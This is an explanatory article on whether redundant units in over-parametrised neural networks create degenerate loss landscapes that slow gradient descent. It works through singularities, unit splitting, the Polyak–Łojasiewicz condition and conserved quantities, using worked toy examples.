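# Whether redundancy in over-parametrised neural networks slows learning through degenerate loss landscapes

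## What is claimed, and what do the terms mean?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, and training adjusts them until the function fits a set of examples. The network is built from units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a constant called a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, the activation function. The ReLU, a very common choice, returns the total if it is positive and zero if it isn't. Units that share the same inputs form a layer, and the number of units in a layer is its width. A deep network feeds the outputs of each layer into the next.

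Much of the theory deals with a network that has a single layer of units between input and output, because the whole thing fits on one line. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, write it as

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)

where x is the input, σ the activation function, m the width, wᵢ the incoming weights of unit i and aᵢ its outgoing weights.

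Suppose units 1 and 2 have the same incoming weights. Their terms then combine into (a₁ + a₂)σ(w₁·x), so only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Outgoing weights of 1 and 4 give the same function as 2 and 3, or −10 and 15. The network has redundancy because merging the two units wouldn't change what it computes. The individual outgoing weights are non-identifiable because the function alone doesn't determine them. All the pairs of outgoing weights with the same sum form a line, along which the function, and so the quality of the fit, stays the same. Networks usually have more units than their task needs, so lines and surfaces like this occur throughout the space of possible weights. Researchers disagree about whether they slow training.

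### Descending a landscape

The loss measures how badly the network fits the training examples. It is typically the average over the examples of some penalty, such as the squared error. For a fixed set of examples, the loss depends only on the weights, so it can be pictured as a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight and the loss as the height.

Gradient descent moves downhill on this landscape. At each step it computes the gradient (the direction of steepest ascent, with a length equal to the slope) and moves the weights a little the opposite way: new weights = old weights − η × gradient. The constant η is the learning rate. Training can diverge if η is too large and is slow if η is very small, according to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). Computing the exact gradient takes one calculation per example, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the dataset,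 as *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) notes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from one example or a small random batch, so each step takes little computation but is noisy. Theorists often study the limit in which the step size goes to zero, where the weights follow a smooth path called gradient flow.

The gradient gives the slope of the loss, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives its curvature, with one eigenvalue for each of a set of perpendicular directions. Curvature governs how fast gradient descent learns. For a single weight w with loss ½λw², the curvature is λ, the gradient is λw, and each step multiplies w by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate. With many weights, each direction has its own λ but they all share one η, which must stay below 2 divided by the largest λ, or the steps overshoot further each time in the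 most sharply curved direction. If the curvatures are 100 and 1, η must stay below 0.02, so the remaining distance in the shallow direction shrinks by less than 2% a step.

The landscape is degenerate in any direction where the Hessian's eigenvalue is zero or close to it. Trained networks usually have such directions. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews measurements that consistently find a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero. Where an eigenvalue is exactly zero, the loss may be constant in that direction, as along the line of merged units above, or it may rise too gently to give a nonzero second derivative, as w⁴ does at w = 0. A degenerate manifold is a surface along which the loss is constant or the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, so the term covers both cases.

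### Linear and sublinear convergence

In the ½λw² example, the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor per step. Mathematicians call this linear convergence, although the error itself falls exponentially and only its logarithm falls in a straight line. If the loss is ¼w⁴ instead, the gradient is w³, which shrinks much faster than w near the solution, so each step covers a smaller fraction of the remaining distance. Under gradient flow, the loss eventually falls as 1/(16t²), where t is time. Convergence is called sublinear when, as here, the error shrinks only as a power of time.

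The same algorithm can show both regimes. *Gradient methods for convex minimization* (2013) proves that gradient descent on a smooth bowl-shaped function has an error of at most order 1/t after t steps, and that convergence becomes linear if the slope is also at least a fixed positive multiple of the distance to the nearest solution.

| Steps taken | Linear: error × 0.9 per step | Sublinear: 1/t³ | Sublinear: 1/t |
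|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.000027 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 |

At 100 steps the 1/t³ process is still ahead, and linear convergence overtakes it only after about 140. From then on the gap widens quickly, because the linear process always needs 22 more steps for another tenfold reduction, while the 1/t³ process has to slightly more than double its total number of steps each time. A proof that one method is "exponentially slower" than another therefore describes their behaviour after many steps, and the slower method may be competitive for someone who stops early.

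### Two meanings of "over-parametrised"

"Over-parametrised" can mean that a network is wider than it needs to be for the function it has to learn, called the target function. In this sense, a network with just as many units as the target requires is exactly parametrised. "Over-parametrised" can also mean that a network has more weights than training examples.

A network can be over-parametrised in the width sense but not in the data sense, or the reverse. A network with ten inputs, five units and one output has 55 weights. If it is trained on 10,000 examples of a function that needs four units, it is over-parametrised in the width sense but far from over-parametrised in the data sense. With 100 units it has 1,100 weights, which is plenty to fit 200 examples, but if the function needs 1,000 units, no setting of those weights computes it. Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling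 Success of Overparameterization*, accordingly treat the width at which a network can solve the task and the width at which it can fit every data point as independent thresholds.

The width sense requires knowing how many units the target needs, which nobody knows for photographs or English text. Researchers therefore use the teacher–student setting, in which they fix one network, the teacher, feed it random inputs and train a second network, the student, to reproduce its outputs. The teacher's width is known, so the student's surplus is too, and a loss of exactly zero is possible whenever the student is at least as wide as the teacher. *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (Xu and Du, 2023) uses the smallest case, a teacher with a single ReLU unit. A student with two or more units solves the task whenever all its active units point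 in the teacher's direction and their lengths add up to the teacher's. For a teacher of length 1, lengths of 0.3 and 0.7 work as well as 0.5 and 0.5.

*The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) argues that the setting is not restrictive, since universal approximation theorems imply that a wide enough network can represent any target. But those theorems guarantee only an arbitrarily close approximation, and the width may have to grow without limit as the error shrinks, so there may be no finite width at which a network exactly fits the target of an ordinary task.

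The two sides have tended to use "over-parametrised" in different senses. Xu and Du, who prove a slow-down, use the width sense. They average the loss over every possible input, which amounts to infinite data, so no student in their setting can be over-parametrised in the data sense. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), whose theory is the best known on the other side, use the data sense. In *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, they treat each training example as an equation and the weights as unknowns. With more unknowns than equations, exact solutions generally exist and form a continuous surface, whose dimension is typically the number of weights minus the number of examples. For 1,000 weights and 100 examples, the dimension is 900. They prove that gradient descent on sufficiently wide networks converges exponentially fast to a point on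 this surface.

That mismatch doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because several recent defences of redundancy explicitly adopt the width sense. These include work by Sareen and colleagues and *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* by Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), who remark that practitioners usually mean the comparison with data. From here on, "over-parametrised" has the width sense unless the text says otherwise.

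### The paradox and a proposed way out

The best-known statement of the claim that redundancy slows learning in deep networks is Orhan and Pitkow's *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2017), which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2018. The paper is about skip connections, extra links that carry a signal past one or more layers and make very deep networks much easier to train. Nobody had a fully satisfactory explanation for this effect. Orhan and Pitkow pointed to singularities, weight settings at which some weights become non-identifiable because units switch off, coincide or become linearly dependent. They argued that singularities "cause degenerate manifolds in the loss landscape that slow down learning", and that skip connections help partly by eliminating them.

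The claim that degeneracy from surplus units slows learning is hard to reconcile with what most people in the field believe, which is that surplus units make training easier. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) summarises this view and the two observations behind it: wide networks are easier to train than narrow ones, and one can prune a trained network (delete many of its weights) with little loss of performance, which suggests that the deleted weights were there to help the optimisation.

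Orhan and Pitkow call this difficulty an "apparent paradox" and attribute it to ambiguous terms. They say that over-parametrisation helps when it increases the model's effective capacity, so that there are many roughly equally good ways to fit the data, but that the degeneracies they study hurt because they reduce effective capacity.

They don't define effective capacity. A workable reading is the range of functions a network can reach through small changes to its current weights, whereas its expressive capacity is the range it could compute with some setting of the weights. For example, if two units in a ten-unit network have merged, so that their incoming weights are identical, the network can still express whatever any ten-unit network can. But shifting outgoing weight from one merged unit to the other doesn't change the network's output, and near its current weights the network behaves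 much like one with nine units.

The proposal is attractive but risks being true by definition. If "over-parametrisation" means redundancy that helps and "degeneracy" means redundancy that hurts, nothing could ever count against it. A worse problem is that the two increase together. Every added unit brings new weights to adjust and new pairs of units that can overlap. Four units make six pairs, and eight make 28. Orhan and Pitkow note that these overlap directions multiply as units are added. Their experiments can't settle which effect is larger, because their main comparison is between networks with the same number of weights, with and without skip connections.

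Some evidence also weighs directly against the capacity explanation. *The critical slowing down in training diffusion models* (2026) studies a simplified version of the diffusion models behind many image generators. Replacing one linear layer with two in succession made gradient descent converge markedly better, even though the extra weights don't let the model express any new functions. The improvement therefore can't come from expressive capacity. Sareen and colleagues go further and argue that redundancy itself is useful, because duplicating units creates additional solutions that compute the same function, and the curvature around these can be more even. The resolution is therefore best treated as a two-part claim to test, namely that the harmful kinds of degeneracy are those that shrink the set of functions a network can reach through small changes to its weights, and that surplus width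 helps to the extent that it enlarges that set.

### Three ways to be slow

Part of the contradiction comes from different meanings of "slower". It can mean that training hits a plateau, a long stretch, often early on, during which the loss hardly falls before it drops again. Orhan and Pitkow meant this kind of slowness, and their opponents don't deny that it exists. Martinelli and colleagues, who hold that extra units open escape routes from bad solutions, grant that nearly flat regions around saddles (points where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead down) can slow training or even trap it.

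Xu and Du's result instead concerns the final approach to a solution. Convergence is linear when one student unit learns one teacher unit, but with two or more student units the loss falls only as 1/t³. The student first turns towards the teacher, then closes most of the gap in length at an exponential rate. It slows down only in the last phase, when the loss is already small. This matters a good deal if one wants a very precise answer, but may otherwise go unnoticed.

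Learning speed can also be measured by the computation needed for a given amount of progress. Two neighbouring layers of width n have n² weights between them, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the arithmetic in every step. If the wider network needs half as many steps, it learns faster on a plot of loss against steps but still uses about twice the computation.

None of these is the same as failing to reach a good solution at all, and much of the case for surplus width is that it helps networks reach one. Şimşek and colleagues trained students to copy a four-unit teacher from 50 random starting points. Students with five units reached a perfect solution only some of the time, while those with 45 did so consistently. This result concerns reliability and is compatible with slow convergence near the solution. Both effects can occur in the same problem. *Local linear convergence of gradient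 methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures* (2026) studies a statistical model that describes data as a blend of bell-shaped clusters. When the right number of clusters is three or more, a fitting algorithm given exactly that number can get stuck in a bad solution. Surplus clusters are essential for the guarantee that it reaches a good one, but they also leave flat directions around that solution, which ordinary gradient descent crosses slowly.

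## How do redundant units make the loss landscape degenerate?

Two derivatives account for most of the flat directions. Take the one-layer network f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x) with a single output. Write e = f(x) − y for its error on an example whose correct answer is y, and let the loss be L = ½⟨e²⟩, where ⟨ ⟩ means the average over the examples. Then

∂L/∂aᵢ = ⟨e σ(wᵢ·x)⟩

∂L/∂wᵢ = aᵢ ⟨e σ′(wᵢ·x) x⟩

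where σ′ is the slope of the activation function.

### Units that switch off, coincide or become dependent

The ReLU and tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, both satisfy σ(0) = 0. With either one, if the incoming weights w₁ are zero, unit 1 outputs zero for every input, so a₁ can take any value without changing the network's output. Likewise, if a₁ = 0, w₁ can take any value. Orhan and Pitkow call both cases elimination singularities.

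In an overlap singularity, the two units have merged, so w₁ = w₂ and the function depends on a₁ and a₂ only through their sum. The gradients for a₁ and a₂ are then both ⟨eσ(w₁·x)⟩. Each row of the Hessian lists how one component of the gradient changes as each weight moves, so Orhan and Pitkow conclude that the rows for a₁ and a₂ are identical. Identical rows give the Hessian a zero eigenvalue, here along the direction that raises a₁ and lowers a₂ by the same amount. When a unit has no output, the gradient for its outgoing weight is always zero, so they conclude that the whole row for that weight is zero.

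This argument is slightly incomplete, because the two gradients agree only while w₁ and w₂ stay equal, and a Hessian row also depends on what happens when w₁ moves alone. That adds a term ⟨eσ′(w₁·x)x⟩, which appears in different columns of the two rows. The term is zero if the network fits every example. It is also zero at a critical point (where the gradient is zero) if the unit's outgoing weight isn't zero, as the formula for ∂L/∂w₁ shows. Elsewhere it can be nonzero. For example, the loss ½(aw − 1)² equals ½ everywhere on the line w = 0, yet its Hessian there has determinant −1 and so no zero eigenvalue. Counting near-zero eigenvalues partway through training, as Orhan and Pitkow do, is therefore an imperfect measure of how close a network is to a singularity.

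In a linear dependence singularity, one unit's output is a weighted sum of the others'. If unit 3 always outputs the sum of units 1 and 2, the network computes (a₁ + a₃)σ(w₁·x) + (a₂ + a₃)σ(w₂·x). Raising a₃ by 1 and lowering a₁ and a₂ by 1 each leaves the output unchanged, and the Hessian row for a₃ is the sum of the rows for a₁ and a₂, with the same caveat about errors. In a linear network, where σ(z) = z, such dependence is unavoidable once there are more units than inputs, because the units then have more weight vectors than the input space has dimensions.

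Orhan and Pitkow say that exact linear dependence arises only in linear networks, and that nonlinear ones only come close to it. This is right for tanh networks. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, use a theorem of H. J. Sussmann to list every setting at which a tanh network with one unit fewer could compute the same function. Either some unit has a zero outgoing weight, or its incoming weights are zero, or two units have equal or opposite incoming weights. ReLU networks are an exception. Since σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, two ReLU units with opposite incoming weights can combine into a linear function. Three such pairs, with incoming weights ±u, ±v and ±(u + v), are therefore linearly dependent, although no two of the six units are the same.

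At these settings, the Fisher information matrix is singular. This matrix measures how precisely the data determine each weight. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) explain that standard criteria for choosing between models fail when it is singular.

### Splitting a unit

Overlap also affects where training can stop. Suppose a narrow network is at a critical point and one of its units has incoming weights w and outgoing weight a. We can replace that unit with two copies that both have incoming weights w and have outgoing weights λa and (1 − λ)a. The function stays the same because the outgoing weights still add up to a. The wider network's gradient is also zero, because both outgoing weights have the gradient ⟨eσ(w·x)⟩, which was already zero, and the gradients for the incoming weights are λ and 1 − λ times the original one.

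This works for every λ, so one critical point of the narrow network becomes a line of critical points of the wider one. Fukumizu and Amari proved this for one added unit. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) adds the converse, that a split point is critical only if the original point was.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to fully connected networks of any depth. Their embedding principle states that a network's loss landscape contains all the critical points of every narrower network. With K extra units, a critical point of the narrower network generally becomes a K-dimensional flat set, whatever the training data. To test this, they trained a two-unit tanh network until its gradient was almost exactly zero, then split one unit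 once and twice. Each split added one zero eigenvalue to the Hessian. The number of clearly negative eigenvalues also rose, from 0 to 1 to 2 on a curve-fitting task and from 3 to 5 to 7 on a small dataset of iris flowers, so the wider networks had more directions in which the loss decreased.

Training can reach such points. Zhang and colleagues trained a 400-unit ReLU network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and stopped when the loss had almost ceased to fall. Apart from those with very small weights, the units formed 58 groups, and the units in each group pointed in nearly the same direction. A network with one unit per group stalled at the same loss and gave the same answer as the original on about 98.5% of 10,000 test images. The large network started from small weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether training from ordinary starting weights leads to the same grouping.

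Unlike copying a unit, adding a new one with a zero outgoing weight and arbitrary incoming weights w′ does not generally preserve critical points, as Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*. The new unit leaves the network's function unchanged, but the gradient for its outgoing weight is ⟨eσ(w′·x)⟩, which is generally not zero while errors remain.

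### Pulling the copies apart

A point on the line of splits may be a minimum or a saddle, depending on what happens to the loss when the copies separate. Shift the first copy's incoming weights by δ and the second's by −λδ/(1 − λ), so that their first-order effects cancel. To leading order the output then changes by

Δf = ½ c a σ″(w·x)(δ·x)², with c = λ/(1 − λ)

where σ″ is the second derivative of the activation function. The loss changes by ⟨eΔf⟩ + ½⟨(Δf)²⟩.

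If the network still makes errors, the first term dominates for small δ, because it is proportional to δ² and the second to δ⁴. Its sign depends on c, which is positive when λ lies between 0 and 1 and negative when λ lies outside that range. It also depends on the matrix A = a⟨eσ″(w·x)xxᵀ⟩. Fukumizu and Amari worked out the consequences for a narrow network at a local minimum with positive curvature in every direction:

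- If A has only positive eigenvalues, the splits with λ between 0 and 1 are local minima and the others are saddles.
- If A has only negative eigenvalues, the splits with λ below 0 or above 1 are the local minima.
- If A has eigenvalues of both signs, every point on the line is a saddle.

With a single input and no bias, A is a number, and part of the line always consists of minima unless A is zero. With many inputs, A can have both positive and negative eigenvalues, so widening can turn a narrow network's bad minimum into a saddle. Ding and colleagues extend the classification to any number of copies and prove that splitting a saddle gives only saddles.

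This analysis doesn't apply to ReLU networks, because σ″ is zero away from the kink at z = 0. ReLU networks can also keep bad minima when widened, in a way that smooth networks generally can't. Fukumizu and colleagues show that if the surplus ReLU units are off for every training example, small changes to their weights don't affect the loss, so a local minimum of the narrow network remains a local minimum of the wide one.

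If the network fits every example, e = 0 and the first term disappears. The remaining term, ½⟨(Δf)²⟩, grows as δ⁴, so halving the distance between the copies cuts the loss sixteenfold, compared with fourfold for ordinary curvature. Sareen and colleagues prove that splitting a unit at a perfect solution leaves the number of non-zero Hessian eigenvalues unchanged. An extra unit with ten inputs and one output adds 11 weights, and therefore 11 zero eigenvalues. For a smooth activation function, only the exchange of outgoing weight between the copies is exactly flat. In the other ten directions the loss rises, but too slowly to produce a non-zero eigenvalue.

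For ReLU units, whether separating the copies changes the loss depends on the data. Fukumizu and colleagues prove that if no training example lies exactly on the copied unit's kink, the copies can separate slightly without changing any output on the training set, so these directions are flat too. If the loss averages over all possible inputs, as in Xu and Du's analysis, some inputs lie close to the kink. The share of inputs that fall between the separated kinks and the error on each are both proportional to δ, so the squared loss grows as δ³.

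### Symmetries and identifiable weights

Some redundancy exists even in exactly parametrised networks. Reordering the units of a layer leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of ten units has 10! (about 3.6 million) equivalent arrangements. This permutation symmetry is discrete and creates no flat direction by itself. Şimşek and colleagues show that adding a single surplus unit joins all these isolated solutions into one connected surface. If the extra unit has a zero outgoing weight, its incoming weights can change freely until they match those of unit 1. Outgoing weight can then shift from unit 1 to the extra unit until unit 1 has none and its own incoming weights are free to change. The two units have then swapped places without any change in the loss, and repeating this process reaches every other arrangement.

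ReLU networks also have a continuous symmetry. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change the function, so each hidden ReLU unit contributes one flat direction. Linear networks have far more because, as Sareen and colleagues describe, any invertible matrix can be inserted between two neighbouring layers along with its inverse. At a width of 10, this allows up to 100 flat directions.

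Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has a whole region of weight settings that the function determines up to these reordering and rescaling symmetries. The maximum number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the function is therefore the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. For a network with ten inputs, five hidden units and one output, which has 61 weights and biases, the maximum is 56.

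Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025), in *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, similarly conclude that when the activation function is a typical polynomial of very high degree, almost every function a fully connected network can compute comes from only finitely many weight settings. For such a convolutional network, which reuses the same few weights across an image, a function typically comes from just one weight setting.

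Redundancy is thus rare among all possible weight settings, but not among the solutions of an over-parametrised network. If a five-unit tanh student matches a four-unit teacher exactly on all inputs, its function needs only four units, so its weights must lie on one of the singular sets. Removing surplus units doesn't always remove the degeneracy. Grillo and Montúfar construct a region of deep ReLU networks in which removing any unit would change the function, but the weights can still vary continuously without changing it, in ways that go beyond the usual symmetries.

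### Flatness from having few data

A network with more weights than training examples has flat directions even if none of its units is redundant. Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, studies networks with a smooth activation function and n parameters, trained on d data points, where n is greater than d. The paper proves that if exact fits exist, they form a smooth surface of dimension n − d (the number of unknowns minus the number of equations), possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the labels. If the network has several outputs, d is the number of outputs times the number of examples. Cooper also proves that exact fits exist if the last hidden layer has at least d units and the activation function is a smooth relative of the ReLU.

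The Hessian on this surface has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zero ones, because each example's squared error curves upwards in a single direction. If a network with 1,100 weights exactly fits 200 examples, its Hessian would have 200 positive eigenvalues and 900 zero ones. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the dimension of the surface, so the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from it.

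The proviso about changing the labels matters because, when a small teacher network produces the labels, the count can fail at solutions that duplicate the teacher's units. For example, a four-unit teacher with ten inputs and one output has 44 weights. If a 100-unit student consists of copies of the teacher's units, its Hessian has at most 44 non-zero eigenvalues, even with 200 examples.

### Three kinds of degenerate set

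What the loss does as the weights leave a degenerate set separates the cases:

- Flat sets of saddles. The loss is constant along the set and falls in at least one direction away from it. They typically arise when a unit splits while the network still makes errors. Part of the same line may consist of local minima, which can hold training for a while.
- Flat sets of minima with ordinary curvature across them. The loss rises quadratically in every direction that leaves the set. Cooper's surfaces belong here, as do the curves that ReLU rescaling traces through an otherwise isolated minimum.
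- Minima where the loss rises more slowly than quadratically. The Hessian has more zero eigenvalues than the set has dimensions. They arise when surplus units duplicate others at a perfect solution, with a fourth-power rise for smooth activation functions and a cubic one for ReLUs under a loss that averages over all inputs.

The loss can rise at different rates around different minima on one connected surface. Şimşek and colleagues count 60 flat pieces in the solution surface of a four-unit student with a three-unit teacher. In 24 of them the surplus unit has a zero outgoing weight, and in the other 36 two units have the same incoming weights. For a smooth activation function with one output and enough data, the loss generally rises quadratically around the 24, but around the 36 it rises only as the fourth power of distance in some directions.

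## Is a flat set of solutions itself an obstacle to gradient descent?

A flat set of solutions does not by itself slow gradient descent. The loss L(x, y) = ½x² doesn't depend on y, so its minima fill the line x = 0 and its Hessian has a zero eigenvalue everywhere. Gradient descent with learning rate η never changes y and multiplies x by (1 − η) at every step, so it converges as fast as it would without y.

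The same reasoning applies to curved surfaces of solutions. The gradient is always perpendicular to the set of nearby points with the same loss, so gradient descent moves down the sides of a valley rather than along its floor. Movement along the floor is unnecessary because every point there is a solution. The speed of descent depends on how steep the sides are.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

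Linear convergence requires the slope to stay large relative to the remaining error. Write L* for the lowest value of the loss and ‖∇L‖ for the length of the gradient. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which takes its name from two mathematicians who published it separately in 1963, says that for some constant μ > 0

½‖∇L‖² ≥ μ(L − L*).

The proof that this gives linear convergence under gradient flow takes three steps:

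1. The weights move with velocity −∇L, so by the chain rule dL/dt = −‖∇L‖².
2. By the PL condition, −‖∇L‖² ≤ −2μ(L − L*).
3. The excess loss E = L − L* therefore satisfies dE/dt ≤ −2μE, which gives E(t) ≤ E(0)e^(−2μt).

*Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) gives a slightly longer argument for ordinary gradient descent. If no eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds β anywhere and the learning rate is 1/β, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2β). Under the PL condition, each step therefore multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − μ/β.

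Neither proof uses the location of the minimum, so both hold whether there is one minimum or a continuum. *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2026) gives an example whose minima form a curved valley and which satisfies the condition with μ ≈ 0.34. In another of its examples, the downhill direction can point away from the solution, but gradient descent still converges linearly.

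The PL condition can't hold across a neural network's whole loss landscape, because it implies L = L* wherever the gradient is zero, and neural networks have saddles and bad local minima. It can hold near a surface of solutions, however. *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (Rebjock and Boumal, 2023) shows that, for a loss with continuous second derivatives, the condition holds near a minimum if and only if the minima there form a smooth surface and the Hessian has positive curvature in every direction perpendicular to it. The curvature along the surface is zero because the gradient is zero everywhere on it. So when the minima form a smooth surface, the condition fails if the Hessian has more zero eigenvalues than the surface has dimensions.

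One half of this equivalence follows from a quadratic approximation of the loss. At a small displacement d perpendicular to the surface, the loss is about ½dᵀHd, where H is the Hessian, and the gradient is about Hd. If λ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of H, then ½‖Hd‖² is at least λ times ½dᵀHd, so the PL constant μ is close to λ.

The surfaces of exact fits that Cooper described pass this test, so the zero eigenvalues there don't affect the speed of convergence. The speed depends on the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest non-zero one, which is the condition number with the zero eigenvalues set aside. The number of steps needed for each tenfold reduction in error is roughly proportional to this ratio.

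That ratio can still make convergence very slow. Karimi and colleagues cite Francis Bach's objection that μ may be so small that the "linear" rate is slower, over any reasonable number of steps, than the sublinear rate for convex functions. With curvatures of 100 and 0.001, for example, the bound shrinks by only one part in 100,000 per step, so a tenfold reduction takes about 230,000 steps. A tiny nonzero eigenvalue can therefore slow gradient descent greatly, whereas an eigenvalue that is exactly zero because the loss is constant in that direction doesn't slow it at all. Measurements that combine the two, such as counts of "near-zero" eigenvalues, can't show whether gradient descent will be slow.

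### One function, fifty times the curvature

Even when the PL condition holds all along a surface, the surface can be much steeper on some stretches than on others. The smallest example is a network with two weights, f(x) = uvx, trained on the single example x = 1 with correct answer 1. Its loss is

L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)²

and its minima are the points on the curve uv = 1. The gradient is (uv − 1) times the vector (v, u). Differentiating again and setting uv = 1 gives a Hessian with v² and u² on the diagonal and 1 in the other two places. Its determinant is u²v² − 1 = 0 and its diagonal adds up to u² + v², so its eigenvalues are 0 and u² + v².

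The network computes f(x) = x at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but the non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second. The largest stable learning rate is 2 divided by this eigenvalue, so it is 1 at the first point and about 0.02 at the second.

If u and v were the only weights, this wouldn't matter much, since a suitable learning rate would give fast convergence at either point. But all the weights of a network normally share one learning rate. Suppose a third weight z adds ½z² to the loss. Near (1, 1) the non-zero curvatures are 2 and 1, and a learning rate of 2/3 cuts the remaining distance in both directions to a third at every step, which is a ninefold reduction in two steps. Near (10, 0.1) the curvatures are 100.01 and 1. The best learning rate is then about 0.0198, and the same ninefold reduction takes 110 steps. The point the weights reach on the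 surface therefore affects how fast the rest of the network learns.

Too large a learning rate doesn't always make training diverge. It can instead move the weights to a flatter part of the same surface. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, derived the exact learning rate above which gradient descent fails on this loss for almost every starting point. For a start close to (10, 0.1), this critical rate is about 0.04, twice the stable limit at that point. At a rate between the two, such as 0.03, gradient descent can't settle near (10, 0.1) but still reaches a solution, generally one with a curvature below 2/0.03, or about 67. Close to the critical rate, the outcome becomes unpredictable, and starting points drawn at random from an arbitrarily small region can end at minima with any curvature up to the stability limit.

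### What decides where training lands

With small steps, the starting weights decide. Under gradient flow, u changes at the rate −(uv − 1)v and v at the rate −(uv − 1)u, so

d(u² − v²)/dt = −2(uv − 1)uv + 2(uv − 1)uv = 0.

The imbalance c = u² − v² therefore never changes. Since (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4(uv)², and uv = 1 at a solution, the curvature u² + v² at the solution the weights reach is √(c² + 4). Weights that start at (10, 0) reach a solution with curvature 100.02, while two equal positive weights reach (1, 1), where the curvature is 2, the lowest of any solution.

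A nonzero conserved imbalance c also guarantees a minimum convergence rate. For this loss, ½‖∇L‖² = (u² + v²)L, and u² + v² is never less than |c|. The PL condition therefore holds along the whole path with μ = |c|, even though it fails at the saddle at the origin. Only paths that start with c = 0 can reach that saddle, as the one from (1, −1) does. However, imbalance leads to a solution where gradient descent is stable only with small steps.

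A similar law holds for ReLU networks. For a ReLU, σ(z) = zσ′(z), so a unit with outgoing weight a and incoming weights w satisfies a·∂L/∂a = w·∂L/∂w. Therefore a² − ‖w‖² stays constant for every hidden unit, whatever the data.

These laws come from the rescaling symmetry, which multiplies u by a constant and divides v by it. A small rescaling moves the weights in the direction (u, −v), which is half the gradient of u² − v² and is perpendicular to the loss gradient. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, show that a quantity is conserved for every dataset exactly when its gradient is perpendicular to the loss gradient of every possible example. Not every symmetry gives a conserved quantity. A linear network whose two layers are 2 × 2 matrices has four independent continuous symmetries but only three independent conserved quantities.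 The remaining symmetry rotates the two hidden units into each other, and it moves the weights in a direction that isn't the gradient of any function.

Real training takes finite steps, which do not exactly conserve u² − v². Each step of gradient descent multiplies it by exactly 1 − η²(uv − 1)², so the change is tiny for a small learning rate and stops once the network fits. Random errors in the labels prevent it from stopping. If the label in a given step is 1 + ξ, where ξ is random noise, the factor becomes 1 − η²(uv − 1 − ξ)², which is below 1 on average even on the curve uv = 1. Stochastic gradient descent with noisy labels and small steps therefore drifts slowly towards the balanced solution at (1, 1). If the labels are consistent and the network fits them all, every example's gradient is zero and the drift stops.

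Independent random noise on every weight has the opposite effect. In *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026) studied the same loss under Langevin dynamics, which adds such noise to gradient flow. Nothing holds the weights in place along the curve, so they wander towards infinity and the curvature grows without limit. The paper points out that the noise in stochastic gradient descent is different because it is stronger in some directions than in others. In the two-weight network, the noise from sampling examples always points along (v, u), at right angles to the direction of rescaling.

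Noise also limits how far the loss can fall. Under the PL condition with a constant learning rate, Karimi and colleagues prove that the loss of stochastic gradient descent converges linearly only down to a floor proportional to the learning rate. The floor disappears if the noise fades near the solution, as it does when the network can fit every example.

### Where the condition fails

If the correct answer in the two-weight example is 0 instead of 1, the loss becomes ½(uv)². The network is now over-parametrised, because the zero function needs no units. The minima are the two lines u = 0 and v = 0, which cross at the origin. As before, ½‖∇L‖² = (u² + v²)L, but u² + v² now falls to zero at the origin, which is itself a solution, so no positive μ works near it. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) use twice this function as their illustration in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the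 Optimization Landscape*.

Rebjock and Boumal's theorem explains why the PL condition fails here. The condition requires the minima of a loss with continuous second derivatives to form a smooth surface, so it must fail wherever two flat pieces of the solution set cross. The slowdown can be limited to paths that end at the crossing. Since c = u² − v² is still conserved, a path that starts with c ≠ 0 ends elsewhere on one of the lines, and its loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2|c|t). A path that starts with u = v ends at the crossing, and its loss falls only as 1/(8t²).

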